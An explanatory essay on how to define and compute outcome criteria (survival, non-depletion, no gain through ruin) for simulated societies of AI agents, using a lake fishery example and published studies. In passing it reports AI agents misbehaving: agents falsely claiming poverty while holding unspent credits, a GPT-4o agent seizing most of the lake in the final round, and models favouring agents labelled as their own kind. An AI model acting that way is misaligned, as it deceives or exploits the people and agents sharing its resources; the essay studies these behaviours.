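# Defining collective flourishing in AI agent societies by computable outcome criteria

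## What it means to check a society's outcome by computation

An agent society is a population of AI agents that act over many rounds in a shared environment, each with its own objective. Language models trading in a simulated market can form one, as can five models fishing the same simulated lake. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires shared rules, real autonomy, and a population large enough to produce patterns that no member produces alone. Five agents on a lake would hardly meet that definition, but the paper's main warning applies to small groups too. How each agent behaves by itself is a poor guide to how the group turns out, so judging the group's outcome requires examining the group itself.

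*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests groups of five agents in a simulated lake fishery, with five runs of 12 rounds for each group. When all five agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini, the lake lasted and every agent survived in every run. When they ran on Mistral Large 3, the lake also lasted in every run, and the group never took more in a round than a full lake can regrow, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were alive at the end. Checking only whether the lake lasted would therefore rate the two groups as equally successful.

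One way to decide is to give the record of each run to a judge, a person or a language model who reads it and rates it. A judge can notice things nobody thought to list, such as a broken promise. The other way is to write an outcome criterion: a condition on what happened in a run (one complete play of the society, start to finish) that a program can evaluate as met or not met. The program reads the log, which records the states and actions of the run, and the same log always gets the same answer. Human judgment has not gone away. It has moved to the writing of the condition, where other people can see it and object to it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, who built the fishery game that Rehm extended, describe success in it as "not relative to human annotators", though they did use a model to sort the agents' conversations into types, and a human checker agreed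 with 72% of its labels. (How far to trust judges is a separate matter.)

Three conditions are candidates for a computable account of a society doing well:

- Every agent survives.
- The agents do not use up the shared resource.
- No agent gains through another's ruin, where ruin means falling below the level an agent needs in order to go on acting.

These are proposed necessary conditions for flourishing, not a full description of it. They differ a good deal in what a program needs to check them.

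### A lake and five agents

A fishery will serve as the running example. It combines the lake from Piatti and colleagues with the food requirement from Rehm. The lake holds at most 100 units of fish. In each round five agents choose their catches at the same time, and whatever they leave behind doubles, up to the capacity of 100. If $S_t$ is the stock at the start of round $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the catch of agent $i$, then

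$$S_{t+1} = \min\Big(100,\; 2\big(S_t - \textstyle\sum_i r_{i,t}\big)\Big).$$

If the stock falls below 5, the lake collapses and the run ends. Otherwise the run lasts 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 units a round. In Rehm's version, an agent can cover a shortfall from savings, but if it can't, it leaves the game for good.

The sustainable yield of a full lake is 50 units, or 10 per agent, because the 50 units left behind will double back to 100. For a smaller stock, the sustainable yield is half of whatever is there. The five agents together need only 35 units, which leaves 15 to spare, so if someone starves or the lake dies, scarcity was not the cause. The agents can also easily empty the lake, by taking 20 units each in the first round.

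The food requirement matters more than it may seem. The original game had none, and an agent that caught nothing simply carried on.

### Where the measures come from

The practice of scoring a group by fixed formulas comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. With one learner, total reward is an obvious score. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number can track a group whose members have partly opposed interests, and they proposed four:

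- Efficiency is the reward that all agents together collect per time step.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that equals 0 when everyone has the same.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. It comes out low if the resource gives out early.
- Peace is the average number of agents free to act. Agents in this game could hit one another with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps.

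The paper's experiment shows why it uses all four measures. The agents gathered apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby. As the agents learned to harvest quickly, they stripped the map, until they were collecting less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Then they learned to knock each other out with the beam. With some agents knocked out at any moment, fewer were harvesting, so the apples could recover. Efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their starting levels, while peace fell steadily. Someone who tracked only efficiency and sustainability would have concluded that the society was improving.

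Piatti and colleagues brought this approach to language models with GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Its main measures, written for the running example with $T = 12$ rounds and $R_i$ for the total catch of agent $i$, are these. Survival time is the last round in which the stock is still above the collapse level:

$$m = \max\{t : S_t > 5\}.$$

Survival rate is the share of runs with $m = 12$. Efficiency compares the total catch with the most that the group could have taken sustainably, which is 12 rounds of 50 units, or 600:

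$$u = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\; 600 - \sum_i R_i\big)}{600}.$$

And equality again uses the Gini coefficient, here for five agents:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2 \cdot 5 \cdot \sum_i R_i}.$$

A group that empties the lake in round 1 catches 100 units, for an efficiency of 100/600, or 16.7%. A group in which each agent takes exactly its 7 units every round catches 420 and scores 70%, as the GPT-5.4 Mini groups did. It is debatable whether they did worse than a group at 100%, since nobody needed the remaining 30% of the fish. With five agents, equality cannot fall below 0.2, its value when one agent has everything. Equality also does not measure poverty, so five agents with one fish each score a perfect 1.

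In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in three settings with the same arithmetic (the fishery, a pasture and a polluted river), and the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations. Several later models sustain the resource when all agents have equal powers. DeepSeek-V3 did so in every run in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025). Ten of the eleven models tested in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) also did so, in a four-agent variant.

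Once many societies keep the lake alive, its survival no longer distinguishes them. Curvo and colleagues also reran GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and both lasted all 12 months in every run, but GPT-4-turbo's efficiency was 100% and GPT-4o's was 59.4%. Each GPT-4o agent caught about 71 tons over the year, or just under 6 a month. The agents would have starved on those catches if each had needed 7 tons a month. They might have fished more under such a requirement, so this is evidence against the measure rather than the model. *Kant-Q* (2026), which tests simple learning programs on the same fishery, contains a more extreme case. With one method, the lake survives all 12 months and no agent ever overfishes, but each agent catches only about 2 tons all year.

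Researchers still report the original measures as a set, as in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), but the same name can refer to different conditions. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) stop counting survival time when the first agent starves or the resource collapses, whichever happens first. If one agent starves in round 3 but the lake lasts to the end, the society's survival time is 12 by GovSim's formula and 3 by theirs. Definitions of over-usage, the share of catches that are too large, also vary. GovSim counts a single agent's catch as too large only if it exceeds the sustainable amount for the whole group, which is 50 units from a full lake. *Kant-Q* sets the limit at one agent's share, which is 10. Rehm found that GovSim's version almost never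 detected over-usage in his runs and replaced it with a test on the group's total catch. Readers can find these differences by comparing the formulas, whereas two judges with different ideas of "survived" might never discover that they disagreed.

### Three things "computable" can mean

A program can check some conditions from the log alone, such as whether every agent lasted 12 rounds or whether the stock ever dropped below 5. All of GovSim's measures can be checked this way, given a few constants such as the 600 above.

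Other conditions concern what comes after the log ends, and for those the program needs the rules of the world. Take a run that ends with all five agents alive, none of them with savings, and 60 units in the lake for the next round. On a log check everything is in order. Now apply the doubling rule. The agents need 35 units, which leaves 25, and the lake regrows to 50. They take 35 again, leaving 15, which becomes 30. Thirty units cannot feed five agents, so in the third extra round at least one of them starves. No cleverer choice of catches avoids this, because the five cannot all live on less than 35 a round and taking more only leaves less. The society passed its test with its failure already settled. (Where exactly the floor for the stock ought to sit is a question of its own.)

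This kind of forecast check is limited because the rules establish only that the lake can survive, and whether it does depends on the agents. From a stock of 80, five agents who take 7 units each can continue indefinitely, while five who take 16 each will empty the lake at once. Behaviour near the end of a run is an especially poor guide to the rest. In one of Borah's variants, a "king" moves last and may take anything that remains. A GPT-4o king that had been taking about 15 units a round took about 75 in round 12, and its stated reason was that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month.

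The third condition, about gain through ruin, requires an even stronger check. Suppose agent B catches too little and starves in round 6 while the lake is full, and from round 7 on, agent A catches 12 units a round, up from 8. A may have gained from B's ruin by taking fish that B would have caught, or it may have been going to raise its catch anyway, since the lake had room for that with B alive. The log is identical in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to run a counterfactual replay, which means running the simulator again with one thing changed, such as keeping B alive, to see what A does.

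Rehm ran a small, well-controlled experiment similar to such a replay. His agents could pass laws, written as short programs, including laws that expelled a member. He took one law from the log of a finished run, edited two entries in it, and put the versions to a vote with the rest of the situation held fixed. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the ballot named an agent whom the law would expel at once, compared with 55% when the expulsion was to come later and the ballot named no one. Because only the law differed, he could attribute the gap to it. Replaying a whole run is harder because the other agents react to the change, later rounds diverge from the original run, and a language model may respond differently to the same input, so one replay is seldom enough.

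### What a finite log can settle

Computer scientists met a version of this problem when they began to prove things about programs that run forever. They distinguish safety properties, under which something bad never happens, from liveness properties, under which something good eventually does. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the formal definition. Treat a property $L$ as a set of infinite runs, namely those that satisfy it. Then $L$ is a safety property if

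$$\forall \sigma \notin L\;\; \exists k\;\; \forall \rho:\;\; \sigma[1..k]\cdot\rho \notin L.$$

In words, every run $\sigma$ that breaks the property has some finite opening stretch, its first $k$ steps, that no continuation $\rho$ can repair.

Survival is a safety property in the fishery, because a starved agent never returns. If agent B starves in round 4, the program can report a failure in that round. The condition "the stock never falls below the floor" works the same way. Success is harder to confirm, because twelve clean rounds show only that nothing went wrong in those rounds, and no finite log by itself can establish "never". Setting a horizon of 12 rounds makes the condition decidable but also weakens it. Knowing the rules of the world partly makes up for the limits of a finite log. In the example with 60 units left, those rules make failure unavoidable two full rounds before anyone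 goes hungry.

No finite log can settle whether a society meets the condition "after any drop, the lake eventually returns to capacity". A lake that has stayed at 40 for a hundred rounds may still recover, and one that has recovered may drop again and stay low. The usual fix is to add a deadline. "After any drop, the lake returns to capacity within five rounds" is a safety property, and a program can check it, but someone has to justify the choice of five. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer can always, in principle, separate the part of a condition that a log can refute from the part that needs a deadline.

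This scheme sorts sets of single runs, so it does not cover the condition on gain through ruin, which compares a run with one that never took place. If the log contains no ruin, nobody can have gained from one, so the check needs no replay. If an agent has been ruined, the check does require a replay, which needs the simulator, the saved state of the lake and the same versions of the agents. Researchers who plan to use this condition therefore have to store all of these from the start.

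## Whose welfare counts, and which quantities can stand for it

All three conditions concern only the agents and their lake. But people usually run agents for a purpose, and the agents' actions can affect others who had no say in them. Anyone writing criteria therefore has to decide whose situation the criteria describe, and that choice can reverse the judgment of whether a society is flourishing.

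Suppose one company owns all five agents in the fishery. Each agent uses 7 units a round to keep going and gives the rest to the company. A colony of herons also feeds at the lake and needs the agents to leave at least 60 units in the water each round. The lake starts every round full. For six rounds, every agent takes 10 units. From round 7 on, agent E catches nothing. It has no savings, so it leaves the game, and the other four take 12 units each until the end.

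For the agents, this run fails in round 7. For the company, it succeeds throughout and improves in round 7, when the total it receives rises from 15 units a round to 20 because there is one fewer agent to feed. For the herons, the run fails from the start, since the harvest leaves 50 units at first and 52 later. These verdicts all come from the same log. "The people the agents act for" may not have a single verdict either, because if five different people had owned the agents, E's owner would have lost out while the other four gained.

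People can also lose through their agents when every agent survives, and a criterion based on agents' survival would miss that loss. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a lender whose agent negotiates with customers' agents and gives less credit to those built on another company's model. One of their experiments gives some evidence for this worry. Claude Opus 4.8 gave up resources to another agent 51% of the time when that agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5.

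A designer who cares about owners can keep the form of the conditions and change the quantity measured, for example by requiring that every owner receive at least 2 units a round. Choosing what to count is harder when the designer cares about the agents' own welfare.

### What each theory of well-being would measure

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families: experience, desire and objective lists. A fourth approach, based on capabilities, matters here because one version uses thresholds.

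On the first view, hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain, and fish counts measure neither. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply hedonism to language agents, which are language models inside a program that gives them memory, goals and plans. They think these agents probably have no pleasure if pleasure is a distinctive felt quality. But many philosophers explain a pleasant experience as one that its subject wants or is pleased to have. On one such theory, pleasure is the representation of an increase in desire satisfaction. A designer could build something like that by having the model work out, after each action, how far the action advanced its goals. A program could log the model's answers, but it would still be unclear whether that text was evidence of any pleasure.

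Desires are easier to find in software. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town in which one agent's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the residents and asked what they would like to do. According to the desire theory, the party's success is good for that agent, and a program can check whether the party took place.

An agent's desires are a problematic measure of its welfare because its designer wrote them. An agent whose prompt tells it to want 7 fish is fully satisfied with a catch of 7, while one told to catch as many as possible is not. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much one line of a prompt can matter. Five language models spend energy on every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate, earn energy by answering exam questions, and shut down when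 they run out. In the competitive version, each is told to maximise its own energy, and in the cooperative version, the group's total. One small model never shut down in the competitive runs, but in the cooperative runs it used 29% of its actions to give energy away and shut down in two runs out of five. That is a loss for an agent that wants energy for itself, but it could have been worthwhile for one that wants the group to have more. Here it probably wasn't, since every agent in the cooperative runs earned less than it spent.

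A researcher could instead look for preferences that did not come from the prompt. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines verbal and behavioural tests for a similar purpose.

Objective lists name things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, that are good for an agent whether or not it wants them. A program can count some of these. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and keeps a library of instructions for each new item it learns to make, so the size of the library is a rough measure of achievement. The difficulty is choosing the list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the questions of who should choose it and whether that choice may override the individual's preferences.

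The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, asks what a person is able to do and to be. Nussbaum's version sets a minimum for each of a list of central capabilities. For a software agent, we would measure the options open to it, such as whether it could have obtained 7 units this round or sent a message, which can differ from what it did. The GPT-4o agents that Curvo and colleagues tested each caught just under 6 tons a month from a lake that would have sustained 10 each. They would fall below a minimum of 7 tons if we measured their catch, but would be well above it if we measured what they could have caught.

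Thresholds suit checkable conditions because such conditions are either met or not met. Pleasure and desire satisfaction come in amounts, so a designer who wants to use them has to find a scale, compare readings between agents and then decide how much is enough. A floor on catch requires only the last decision, and measurement errors matter only near the floor. People who disagree about well-being can also often accept the same floor, since an agent that has shut down for good has no experiences, pursues no goals and achieves nothing further. But a floor is crude, since a floor of 7 treats a catch of 12 the same as a catch of 7, and a catch of 6.9 the same as zero. The fishery's rules set the floor at 7, but in a less artificial society someone would have to justify the number.

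### Whether the agents have welfare at all

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI agents have welfare, meaning that their lives can go better or worse. They say that language agents have beliefs and desires according to most theories of those states. According to leading theories of well-being, satisfied desires or achievements are good for whoever has them, and anything that can possess such a good has welfare.

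The usual objection is that well-being requires consciousness, which AI agents may lack. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply by imagining a being that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. If satisfying its desires did nothing for its welfare, it would be odd for all those satisfied desires to start counting once the being had a single unchanging experience, such as a blank white visual field. Consciousness therefore does not seem to be a general requirement for welfare, separate from what particular goods require. This is a good argument against one version of the objection. It is weaker against the view that a state without any possible connection to experience was never a desire in the first place, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge but regard as a minority position. They do not consider their case conclusive, but they give its conclusion a significant probability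 and therefore urge extreme caution in how people treat such agents.

Cassel and colleagues, writing a year later, still treat the question as open. They cite work arguing that near-future systems could realistically be conscious or robustly agentic, and other work arguing that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. Their own experiments test whether models act as if other models had welfare, by comforting a struggling agent or giving up computing time for it. All five models did so at least sometimes, but this is evidence about how the helping model behaves and gives little evidence about whether the model being helped has welfare. They also admit that they relied on human ideas of what is good for someone, counting kindness and finished tasks as benefits to a model without knowing that they are.

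Some researchers describe their simulations in terms of life and death without making any claim of this kind. Hansen and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "survival" only as an analogy. An agent that exhausts its budget stops operating, but they don't imply that it is a living thing. The analogy is also loose because a stopped agent in their game starts again if another agent donates energy, whereas a starved agent in Rehm's fishery never returns. Which agents stopped also depended largely on the prices the researchers set. When larger models paid more per token, the two largest shut down in every run, but when all models paid the same rate, no agent shut down.

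A survival criterion is still usable if the agents have no welfare, because it shows which members can go on acting. But its weight in a conflict depends on whether they have welfare. In the example with the herons, the company gains when agent E drops out. There is a loss to weigh against that gain only if E has welfare of its own.

### Whether a group can flourish apart from its members

People speak of a team or a firm as doing well, and they may or may not mean something beyond its members. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, distinguishes four positions:

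- Groups have no well-being. This seems right for a crowd waiting outside a shop.
- A group's well-being is a mathematical function of its members' well-being. (Which function to use is a question for later.)
- It depends partly on the members' well-being and partly on something else, such as whether the group achieves its mission.
- It does not depend on the members' well-being at all, as may be true of a company whose good consists in profit and market share.

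Wiland suspects that the right answer varies with the kind of group, which seems sensible.

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, gives an example against treating a group's welfare as the sum of its members' welfare. If a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason, its employees and shareholders are all better off, but it is hard to see that the company is. Takahashi also argues that organised groups can achieve things and have goals, which are at least close to desires. Most theories of well-being would then apply to these groups.

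In *Group Agents and Moral Status*, Lovett and Riedener (2021) argue that organisations have no welfare because they are not conscious and welfare requires consciousness. Takahashi agrees that organisations are not conscious but disputes that welfare requires consciousness. The same dispute arises over software agents, so anyone who accepts that an agent can have welfare without consciousness has given up the simplest reason for denying welfare to a group.

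Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are in that position, but they deny that groups have welfare for a different reason. A marionette may behave in complicated ways, but it has no desires, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They think companies are similar. If Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer files the papers because of what the lawyer believes about Microsoft's action. By this test, a law that a society of agents passes by vote doesn't express the society's desire, since each vote depends on what an agent thinks about the law. The test doesn't exclude patterns that no member had in mind, such as the fights between apple-gatherers that let the apples recover in the experiment by Perolat and colleagues, but such unintended patterns are poor candidates for desires.

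Lomas, Snower and colleagues (2026), in *Human Flourishing from a Complex Adaptive System Perspective*, approach collective flourishing through what groups do. They count an orchestra's performance of a symphony, which is not the sum of many individual symphonies, as part of the orchestra's own flourishing. They also list resilience, adaptability and coherence as signs that a group is functioning well. One of the paper's reviewers, whose comments the journal published, thought this definition read more like resilience, "the group's capacity to keep going in more or less its current form". That complaint seems fair, since a protection racket can also be resilient, adaptable and coherent.

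A program can compute many group-level quantities even if this dispute is never settled. It can test resilience, for instance, by lowering the stock in the simulator and recording what the agents do. The dispute matters when something benefits the group but harms a member. Rehm's agents could pass laws expelling one another, and a fishery that expels a member has fewer agents to feed and may last longer. If the group's flourishing counted apart from its members' welfare, the expulsion might be an improvement. The survival condition rules out that conclusion, so the three conditions are not neutral in this dispute.

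### Five agents who take 7 fish each

Five agents, each running one line of code, could meet all three conditions for any number of rounds. Suppose each agent takes exactly 7 units every round, never sends a message and never changes its behaviour. Together they take 35 units from a full lake, which refills before the next round. Every agent survives, the lake stays full, and nobody gains from ruin because nobody is ruined.

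Few people would call this flourishing. On an objective-list view, it includes no friendship and hardly any achievement. On a desire theory, the verdict depends on what the prompts told the agents to want. On the capability approach, it depends on whether the agents chose not to talk or had no way to, and a record of catches alone would look the same in either case. The herons do well, with 65 units left in the water, but the company that owns the agents gets nothing.

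A program can also detect whether a society is vulnerable to a shock. Suppose a disease cuts the lake to 60 units at the start of a round. As in the earlier example with 60 units left, five agents without savings cannot all survive. In a second society, each agent takes 10 units per round and saves 3, so after three rounds each has saved 9. If the disease strikes then, all five can stop fishing for a round and live on their savings while the lake refills. When no shock occurs, the logs of both societies pass all three conditions, even though only the society with savings could survive the disease.

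A defender of the conditions can reply that they are minimum requirements and were never meant to define flourishing, so a society could meet them without flourishing. Bednar (2023), in *Governance for Human Social Flourishing*, similarly calls one of them, sustainability, a precondition of flourishing in human societies. Her account also includes dignity, community and beauty, and she warns that none of the four is easy to measure.

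I think the reply succeeds, but it gives up a good deal.

A program that checks only floors can show that a society is not flourishing, but it cannot show that one is. Choosing between two societies that both pass requires further criteria or a judge. Each floor also needs an argument that it is necessary for flourishing. For example, an agent that knowingly spends its last energy to revive others fails the survival condition, but a desire theorist might not consider this a failure.

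Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, describe the same gap in work on making AI safe for people. A system trained only to avoid a list of harms can end up in a wide middle region where it is "not-unsafe" but does little good. They want developers to aim at human flourishing as well, with users and communities deciding what that means for them, because imposing the designers' idea of a good life would be paternalistic. They also grant that avoiding harm is easier to measure and to justify across different values, which is the best case for starting with floors.

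### Metrics for human flourishing

Measures of human flourishing include much more. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes six dimensions for judging how AI affects human lives, and combines survey answers with records such as injuries or savings. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent in the fishery.

| Dimension | Examples of measures for people | Nearest quantity in the fishery |
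|---|---|---|
| Physical | Self-rated health, injuries, life expectancy | Rounds survived, catch compared with 7 |
| Emotional | Life satisfaction, distress | None, unless the agents have experiences |
| Financial | Savings, debt, job security | Savings |
| Relational | Loneliness, trust, volunteering | Messages and gifts, if the game allows them |
| Spiritual | Meaning, purpose, hope | None |
| Planetary | Biodiversity, resource depletion | Stock at the start of each round |

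The survival and non-depletion conditions cover parts of the physical and planetary rows. Surveying the agents could fill the emotional and spiritual rows, but a model's answers reflect its training and its prompt, and nobody yet knows what else they reflect.

Ruan and colleagues combine all their dimensions into a weighted total, but add floors so that a large gain in one dimension cannot hide a collapse in another. They would ordinarily approve a use of AI only if it improves the total compared with what would have happened otherwise, leaves no important dimension below a threshold agreed in advance, and imposes no unacceptable loss on any affected group. The result must also hold under different weights and measures, and no feasible alternative may do better. In their invented example, a firm introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the workers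 report less autonomy, security and meaning in their work. The project does not pass, so the firm has to redesign it.

The floors here limit the pursuit of something positive, which the three conditions lack. The positive part is still untried: Ruan and colleagues have not calibrated the weights or tested the framework in the field. It also has a peculiarity that the fishery brings out. They define the return on an intervention as the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent,

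$$\text{RoF} = \frac{F_{t+1} - F_t}{C_t}.$$

The formula measures improvement, not how well anyone is doing. The five agents who take 7 fish forever therefore score zero, which may seem right, but so does a society of busy, sociable agents that has reached a high level and stays there.

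## Writing the survival condition

Of the three conditions, "every agent survives" is the simplest to state. Suppose the log holds, for each agent $i$ and round $t$, a value $a_{i,t}$ that is 1 if the agent can still act at the end of the round and 0 if it can't. Call the five agents that begin the run the founders, written $F$, and let $T$ be the horizon. Then the condition is

$$\forall i \in F,\;\forall t \le T:\quad a_{i,t} = 1.$$

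Published simulations mostly use looser survival conditions. They differ over when $a_{i,t}$ becomes 0, which agents belong in $F$, how many agents must survive, and for how long. Some of these differences are large enough to change which of two societies did better.

### What counts as an agent's end

In the fishery, an agent's end is starvation. If $w_{i,t}$ is what agent $i$ has saved before round $t$, the rule is

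$$r_{i,t} + w_{i,t} < 7 \;\Rightarrow\; a_{i,s} = 0 \text{ for all } s \ge t.$$

An agent can go bankrupt without dying. One with no savings that catches 7 units carries on as before. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Their energy drained constantly, recharging cost credits, and an agent died when its energy reached zero, so one without credits could live on for a while. The researchers compared messages with the credit ledger and confirmed 32 in which an agent claimed to be poor while holding unspent credits. A program should therefore detect an agent's death from its energy record, never from its messages.

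An operator may also delete an agent for reasons unrelated to how the society is doing, for instance because a cheaper model has come out. Medical researchers usually count patients who leave a trial early as alive up to the day they left and conclude nothing about what came after. Similarly, if the operator deletes agent $i$ in round $d_i$, the survival condition applies to that agent only for $t < d_i$. This works only if the deletion had nothing to do with the agent's prospects. Otherwise, an operator could keep starvation deaths out of the record by deleting every agent that was about to starve.

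Removal by vote is harder to classify, because the society does it to itself. Akkil and colleagues count it as a death. Rehm records it separately from starvation. If $R$ founders starve and $X$ are voted out, the two conditions are

$$R = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R + X = 0.$$

If a survival condition is meant to show which members can go on acting in the society, $R + X = 0$ is the better reading, because an expelled agent can't. The case for the looser condition, $R = 0$, is that an expelled agent may be all right. Rehm told his voters in one story that the expelled agent takes up a different profession and does well, and in another that it does not survive for long. The log of the lake would be the same in both.

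### Revival

In some simulations, such as the one that Hansen and colleagues built, a donation can revive an agent that has shut down. The program can then require that no agent ever goes down, which is the strict condition above, or only that every agent is up at the end:

$$\forall i \in F:\quad a_{i,T} = 1.$$

This second version would pass a society that leaves an agent switched off for 29 rounds and revives it in the 30th. A compromise is to allow interruptions of at most $k$ rounds. In addition to being up at the end, each agent must then be active at least once in any $k+1$ consecutive rounds:

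$$\forall i \in F,\;\forall t \le T-k:\quad \sum_{s=t}^{t+k} a_{i,s} \ge 1.$$

One can also drop the yes-or-no form and measure the share of all possible agent-rounds in which agents were active:

$$D = \frac{1}{|F|\,T}\sum_{i \in F}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}.$$

The choice of condition changes which groups did better in Hansen and colleagues' experiments. Their runs have five agents and last up to 30 rounds, for a maximum of 150 agent-rounds. Adding up their figures for each agent in the main experiment gives about 109 active agent-rounds for the competitive groups, where each agent pursued its own energy, and about 112 for the cooperative groups, where agents pursued the group's energy. The cooperative groups did slightly better by that measure. They did worse by the strict condition, because 2.6 agents per run shut down at least once, compared with 2 in the competitive groups. Donations explain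 both results, because they revived the two largest models but left the smaller ones worse off.

The split between active time and survival is wider for the largest model in a variant without discussion between the agents. Cooperation raised the model's active time from 15.6 to 23.6 rounds, but also raised the share of runs in which it shut down from 80% to 100%.

Whether an agent's revival should cancel its end depends on what the agent retains. If it returns with its memory and goals intact, the interruption was a pause, and a small $k$ seems fair. If the operator restarts the model from its original prompt with an empty memory, the result is closer to a new agent with the same name.

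### Copies and newcomers

The simplest way to include newcomers is to count heads. If $M$ is the set of everyone who was ever a member, a headcount condition requires

$$\sum_{j \in M} a_{j,T} \ge |F|.$$

Akkil and colleagues treat the starting population of ten as the break-even point in this way. New agents can join a town if its residents pass a proposal to create one, but none ever did. In one town, where only three agents were alive at the end, the residents proposed a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and two survivors published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared on the roster. A program that counted each passed proposal as a new agent would have reported four agents instead of three.

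Counting heads has an obvious defect once agents can copy themselves. If founders B to E starve and A makes four copies of itself, the headcount is back to five. One could count lines of descent instead. Let $L_i$ contain founder $i$ and all of its copies, and require that somebody in each line is alive:

$$\forall i \in F\;\;\exists j \in L_i:\quad a_{j,T} = 1.$$

Under this rule, A and its copies are one survivor out of five. But suppose E copies itself in round 3 and the original starves in round 6. E's line has survived, although the copy knows nothing of rounds 4 to 6. The company that owns the agents may not care about the difference, but someone who cares about E's own welfare probably should. Under the constitution in *Emergence World*, agents may fork or rename themselves, and responsibility carries over to every version unless the agents agree to revoke it. It would be odd to hold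 a copy responsible for what the original did while denying that it continues the original in any way. But responsibility can pass to several copies at once, and it is less obvious that survival can.

Copies also have to eat, and the 50 units that a full lake yields each round can feed seven agents but not eight. This suggests treating newcomers asymmetrically. They should not make up for lost founders, but once they exist, the society should have to keep them alive too. If agent $j$ joins in round $b_j$ (with $b_j = 1$ for founders), the condition becomes

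$$\forall j \in M,\;\forall t \text{ with } b_j \le t \le T:\quad a_{j,t} = 1.$$

Whether a larger population is better in itself is a question for welfare functions.

None of this works where agents die of old age. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a grid world in which language-model agents gather food and reproduce, each agent has a fixed lifespan and also dies if its energy reaches zero. Some runs last well over 2,000 steps, and by step 398 the agents in the message log already have names such as "offspring15" with further generations tacked on. If the horizon is longer than a lifespan, no founder can survive, however well the society is doing. The natural repair is to require that nobody dies early. With a lifespan of $\ell$ rounds, the last round checked for agent $j$ becomes the smaller of $T$ and $b_j + \ell - 1$. But a society in which everyone lives out a full life and nobody reproduces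 would pass that test and then be empty, so it needs a second clause that sets a minimum population $n$ in every round:

$$\forall t \le T:\quad \sum_{j \in M} a_{j,t} \ge n.$$

### All, a share, or at least one

Where agents don't age, the designer can require any share $\theta$ of the founders to be alive at the end:

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} a_{i,T} \ge \theta.$$

Setting $\theta = 1$ requires every agent in $F$ to survive, and $\theta = 1/|F|$ requires at least one to survive. The Mistral Large 3 groups described earlier, which averaged 1.6 survivors out of five agents, met the weakest version of the condition in every run but never met the strictest.

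The share of agents that must survive should depend partly on how many could have survived. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four agents each have a power supply that drops by one unit a turn, and an agent that reaches zero shuts down permanently. In the hardest setting, each starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to last the game's 13 turns. A shared battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws exactly 2.5. But an agent may draw up to 5 in a turn, so two agents can empty the battery and leave the others without enough to survive. Models that refused to use a forbidden grid, which supplies hospitals and homes, had a survival rate of only about half. A threshold of $\theta = 0.5$ would count that as a success, even though the agents failed entirely because of how they shared the power. When all agents can survive, there is little reason to set $\theta$ below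 1.

Akkil and colleagues define a collapsed society as one with fewer than half of its starting agents still operating. Three of their five towns ended below that threshold, but they labelled only one of them collapsed. Another had no living agents by their count, yet they gave it a label that requires an intact population. They chose the best overall fit for each town by hand, and using a formula instead would prevent this kind of mistake.

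The share should also be computed for each run before it is averaged over runs. In one of Rehm's settings, four groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents kept all five members and one group lost all five. The average of 4 survivors out of 5 would be the same if every group had lost one member.

### How long the horizon should be

An agent in the hardest setting of Mohammadi and Yavari that never draws any power still lasts nine turns on what it started with. A nine-turn run would report full survival for a group that did nothing at all. If agents begin with savings $w_0$ and use $c$ per round, survival tells us nothing about their conduct unless

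$$T \ge \frac{w_0}{c}.$$

In the fishery, agents start with no savings, but the lake serves as a reserve. Suppose the group takes 51 units every round, one more than a full lake can replace. The stock at the start of rounds 1 to 6 is 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, and the agents empty the lake in round 6. A check after round 5 would show all five agents alive and well fed.

Real runs fail on a similar schedule. When Rehm let the lake's capacity shrink to 56, all five GPT-5.4 Mini groups without laws ended after seven rounds. Each group reached a seventh round, so at least one agent must have been alive after the sixth. The groups therefore score 100% on "at least one survivor" at a horizon of 6 rounds and 0% at a horizon of 12.

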